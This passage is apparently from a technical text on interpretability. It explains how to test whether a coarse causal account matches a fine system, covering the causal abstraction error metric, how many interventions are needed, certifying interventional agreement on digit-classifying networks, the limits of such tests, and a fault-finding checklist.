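4. Run both models, coarse-grain the fine result, and measure the distance between the two outcomes. Here the fine model gives 8.6 litres and the coarse model gives 7, so the distance is 1.6.
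5. Repeat and take the average.

In symbols,

CAE = average of D(coarse outcome under do(i), C(fine outcome under do(j))),

where i is the coarse intervention, j is a fine intervention that realises it, and D is the distance. If every split of the ten litres is equally likely, the average is 1 litre. A version that works in the other direction draws the fine intervention first and uses C to find the coarse one.

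The third step is necessary because an account of a large system usually covers only a few of its parts, on the assumption that the rest don't matter. In the backup-path example, the output y is 1 if m is 1 or if two other variables, a and b, differ. The account omits a and b and describes y as a copy of m, which is normally accurate because a and b are both 0. If the test sets m, a and b by separate coin tosses, then in a quarter of trials m is 0 and a differs from b, so y is 1 but the account predicts 0. The test has to vary a and b independently because giving them the same value would never reveal the backup path.

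Causal scrubbing, a related method, has the same limitation if it uses only ordinary inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how the method replaces a network's activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, then checks whether the behaviour stays the same. If a and b are 0 on every available input, none of these replacements will change them.

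The tester must also distinguish irrelevant variables from internal ones. A wire carrying a signal from one part of a circuit to another may not appear in the coarse description, but disturbing it would make even a correct account fail. Méloux and colleagues exclude such wires from the test. In most of their ten systems, this leaves no omitted variables to disturb, so the evidence for this part of CAE comes mainly from the small designed failures. Disturbing omitted variables can also raise the error of a correct account, as it did in the example with a value that never occurs naturally.

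CAE can show where an account stops being accurate. In a thin gas, with a density of 0.05 in the simulation's units, the error in predicting pressure was 0.023 for the ideal gas law and 0.014 for the van der Waals equation, which allows for the particles' size and attraction. The van der Waals equation remained accurate up to higher densities, but both failed almost completely above 0.45. The ideal gas law was slightly better at predicting volume and temperature in the thin gas. Each score used only ten samples, so these small differences mean little.

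### How many interventions are enough

In most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to distinguish a broken description from a correct one. The gas needed more because its measurements varied more between runs.

The number of random interventions needed to find an error depends on how rare the error is, not on the size of the network. If an account is wrong on a fraction p of interventions, the chance that n random interventions all miss the error is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance of finding at least one failure therefore requires about 3/p interventions, or 300 for an error that affects one case in a hundred. Méloux and colleagues confirmed this pattern on transformers that rank lists of 2 to 15 items. The incorrect account they tested failed only when the first item was the smallest, which happens less often in longer lists. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the list's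 length, at about 2.5 per item.

The figure of 30 comes from comparing a broken description with a known correct one, which someone testing a new account doesn't have. They need to know how large the error might be. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a simple 95% margin for any score between 0 and 1:

√(ln 40 / 2n).

With 30 interventions the margin of error is ±0.25, and reducing it to ±0.05 takes 738 interventions. If all 30 interventions agree exactly with the account, it could still be wrong in almost 10% of cases, based on a sharper calculation for yes-or-no results.

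This margin is valid only if the tester fixes n in advance. A tester who watches the results and stops when they look good needs a wider margin, valid at every possible stopping point, which Asiaee also provides. A tester may also want to sample suspected failures more often. Suppose 10% of interventions are suspicious, the account fails on all of these and no others, and the tester draws them half the time. The raw failure rate would be 50%. Weighting each suspicious case by 0.1/0.5 and each other case by 0.9/0.5 corrects the estimate to 10%.

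The mix of interventions is part of the claim, as the mix of diets is in the cholesterol example. Swapping each internal variable with probability 0.1 tests the relation under mild disturbances, while a probability of 0.5 tests it under much more severe ones.

### Certifying agreement instead of estimating it

Random sampling estimates how often an account fails. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) try to guarantee that the account doesn't fail on any intervention below a certain cost.

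The networks take images of three handwritten digits as input. If the first digit is below 5, the network must classify whether the left of the other two digits is 5 or more. Otherwise, it must do the same for the right one. In the images available for observation, digits of 5 or more are close to red and smaller ones are close to green, so a network could make no mistakes on these images while relying on colour instead of shape.

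Networks trained only on such images scored 100% on new ones. But the intended account, in which the network uses shape, was wrong on 32% of small interventions. An intervention counted as small if its distance from the original image was at most 1, where recolouring a digit counts as the change in hue (from 0 for green to 1 for red) and replacing it with a digit from the other size group counts as 1. The account's prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the network's output probability by more than 0.05. More data of the same kind didn't help. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new ones, yet gave the wrong answer on 26% of edits to a single digit. When one training digit in ten had a random hue, the error rate on these edits fell to 3%.

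To find out what a network relies on, the researchers begin with every account that fits the observations. They find the intervention requiring the fewest resources for which two of these accounts predict different results, perform it on the network, and discard the accounts that the result contradicts. They repeat this until no intervention within the resource limit can separate the remaining accounts. If the true account was among the candidates, every remaining account matches the network, up to the chosen tolerance, on all allowed interventions within that limit.

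A simpler version with only red and green ink shows why this can be quick. The observed data never include a small red digit or a large green one, so two yes-or-no answers are unknown for each of the three digits, which leaves 64 candidate accounts. Each intervention can at best halve the number of candidates, so no method can guarantee to identify one account in fewer than six interventions. This method never needed more than six for interventions that change at most two variables.

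With continuous colours and a cost limit of 0.5, certification took an average of 13.6 interventions per image, out of about 212 allowed. The certificate was correct in all 1,728 runs where the true account was among the candidates.

The guarantee fails without warning if the true account isn't among the candidates. In some networks, the researchers added a second route for information about the first digit, so that overwriting the unit that supposedly represented it had no effect. Every candidate predicted an effect, so the method didn't test this intervention, because it tests only those on which the candidates disagree. When such internal interventions were allowed with a cost limit of 1, 97% of the certificates were wrong.

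Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of the wrong certificates. This is close to the earlier formula's result, which gives a certificate that fails on 5% of interventions a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 random checks. Random checks are therefore worth running even after a formal guarantee. These networks were built with one internal unit per digit, whereas a language model would first need a learned alignment map, which could itself be wrong.

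### What these tests cannot settle

A contrived map can pass every test. CAE takes the map as given, so the non-linear representation dilemma applies to CAE too. Contrived maps are harder to construct if each coarse variable must have its own group of fine variables, or if the test disturbs several variables at once, but neither condition rules them out.

The tests also reveal little about individual cases when the system is random. Suppose two models both predict that half of patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it. In one model the same patients recover either way, while in the other the treatment cures one half and harms the other. Every average effect is the same in both models, but what would have happened to a particular patient differs. Testing for this difference requires matching the random events in the fine model with those in the coarse model, which Méloux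 and colleagues leave for future work.

A consistency test cannot determine whether a level of description is useful. The MOS 6502 processor can be validly described in terms of either its logic gates or its instructions, but someone repairing it may need the gates, while a game programmer needs the instructions. Researchers also don't fully agree on what a good explanation must preserve. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines eight ways of measuring whether an explanation is faithful to a model, and argues that the concept of faithfulness does not settle the choices on which they differ.

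### A checklist for finding the fault

The checks below start with ordinary behaviour and then cover interventions. For a learned world model, one way to check the effects of interventions is to test latent rollout consistency.

| Order | Sign of failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine states with the same coarse state have different coarse futures | The coarse state omits something needed for prediction |
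| 2 | Single steps are accurate, but long runs drift | The model lacks memory, or its errors build up |
| 3 | Ordinary behaviour matches, but setting a coarse variable gives the wrong result | A causal link is false, missing or reversed |
| 4 | Different ways of making the same coarse change have different effects | The coarse variable merges states that should stay separate |
| 5 | Outputs match, but intermediate values don't | Two errors in the coarse model cancel |
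| 6 | Disturbing supposedly irrelevant variables changes the result | The account omits a real influence |
| 7 | The account fails only under some conditions | Someone is using it outside its valid range |
| 8 | An untrained network or an absurd algorithm matches equally well | The map is too flexible |
| 9 | All remaining accounts agree, but random interventions contradict them | The right account was never among the candidates |
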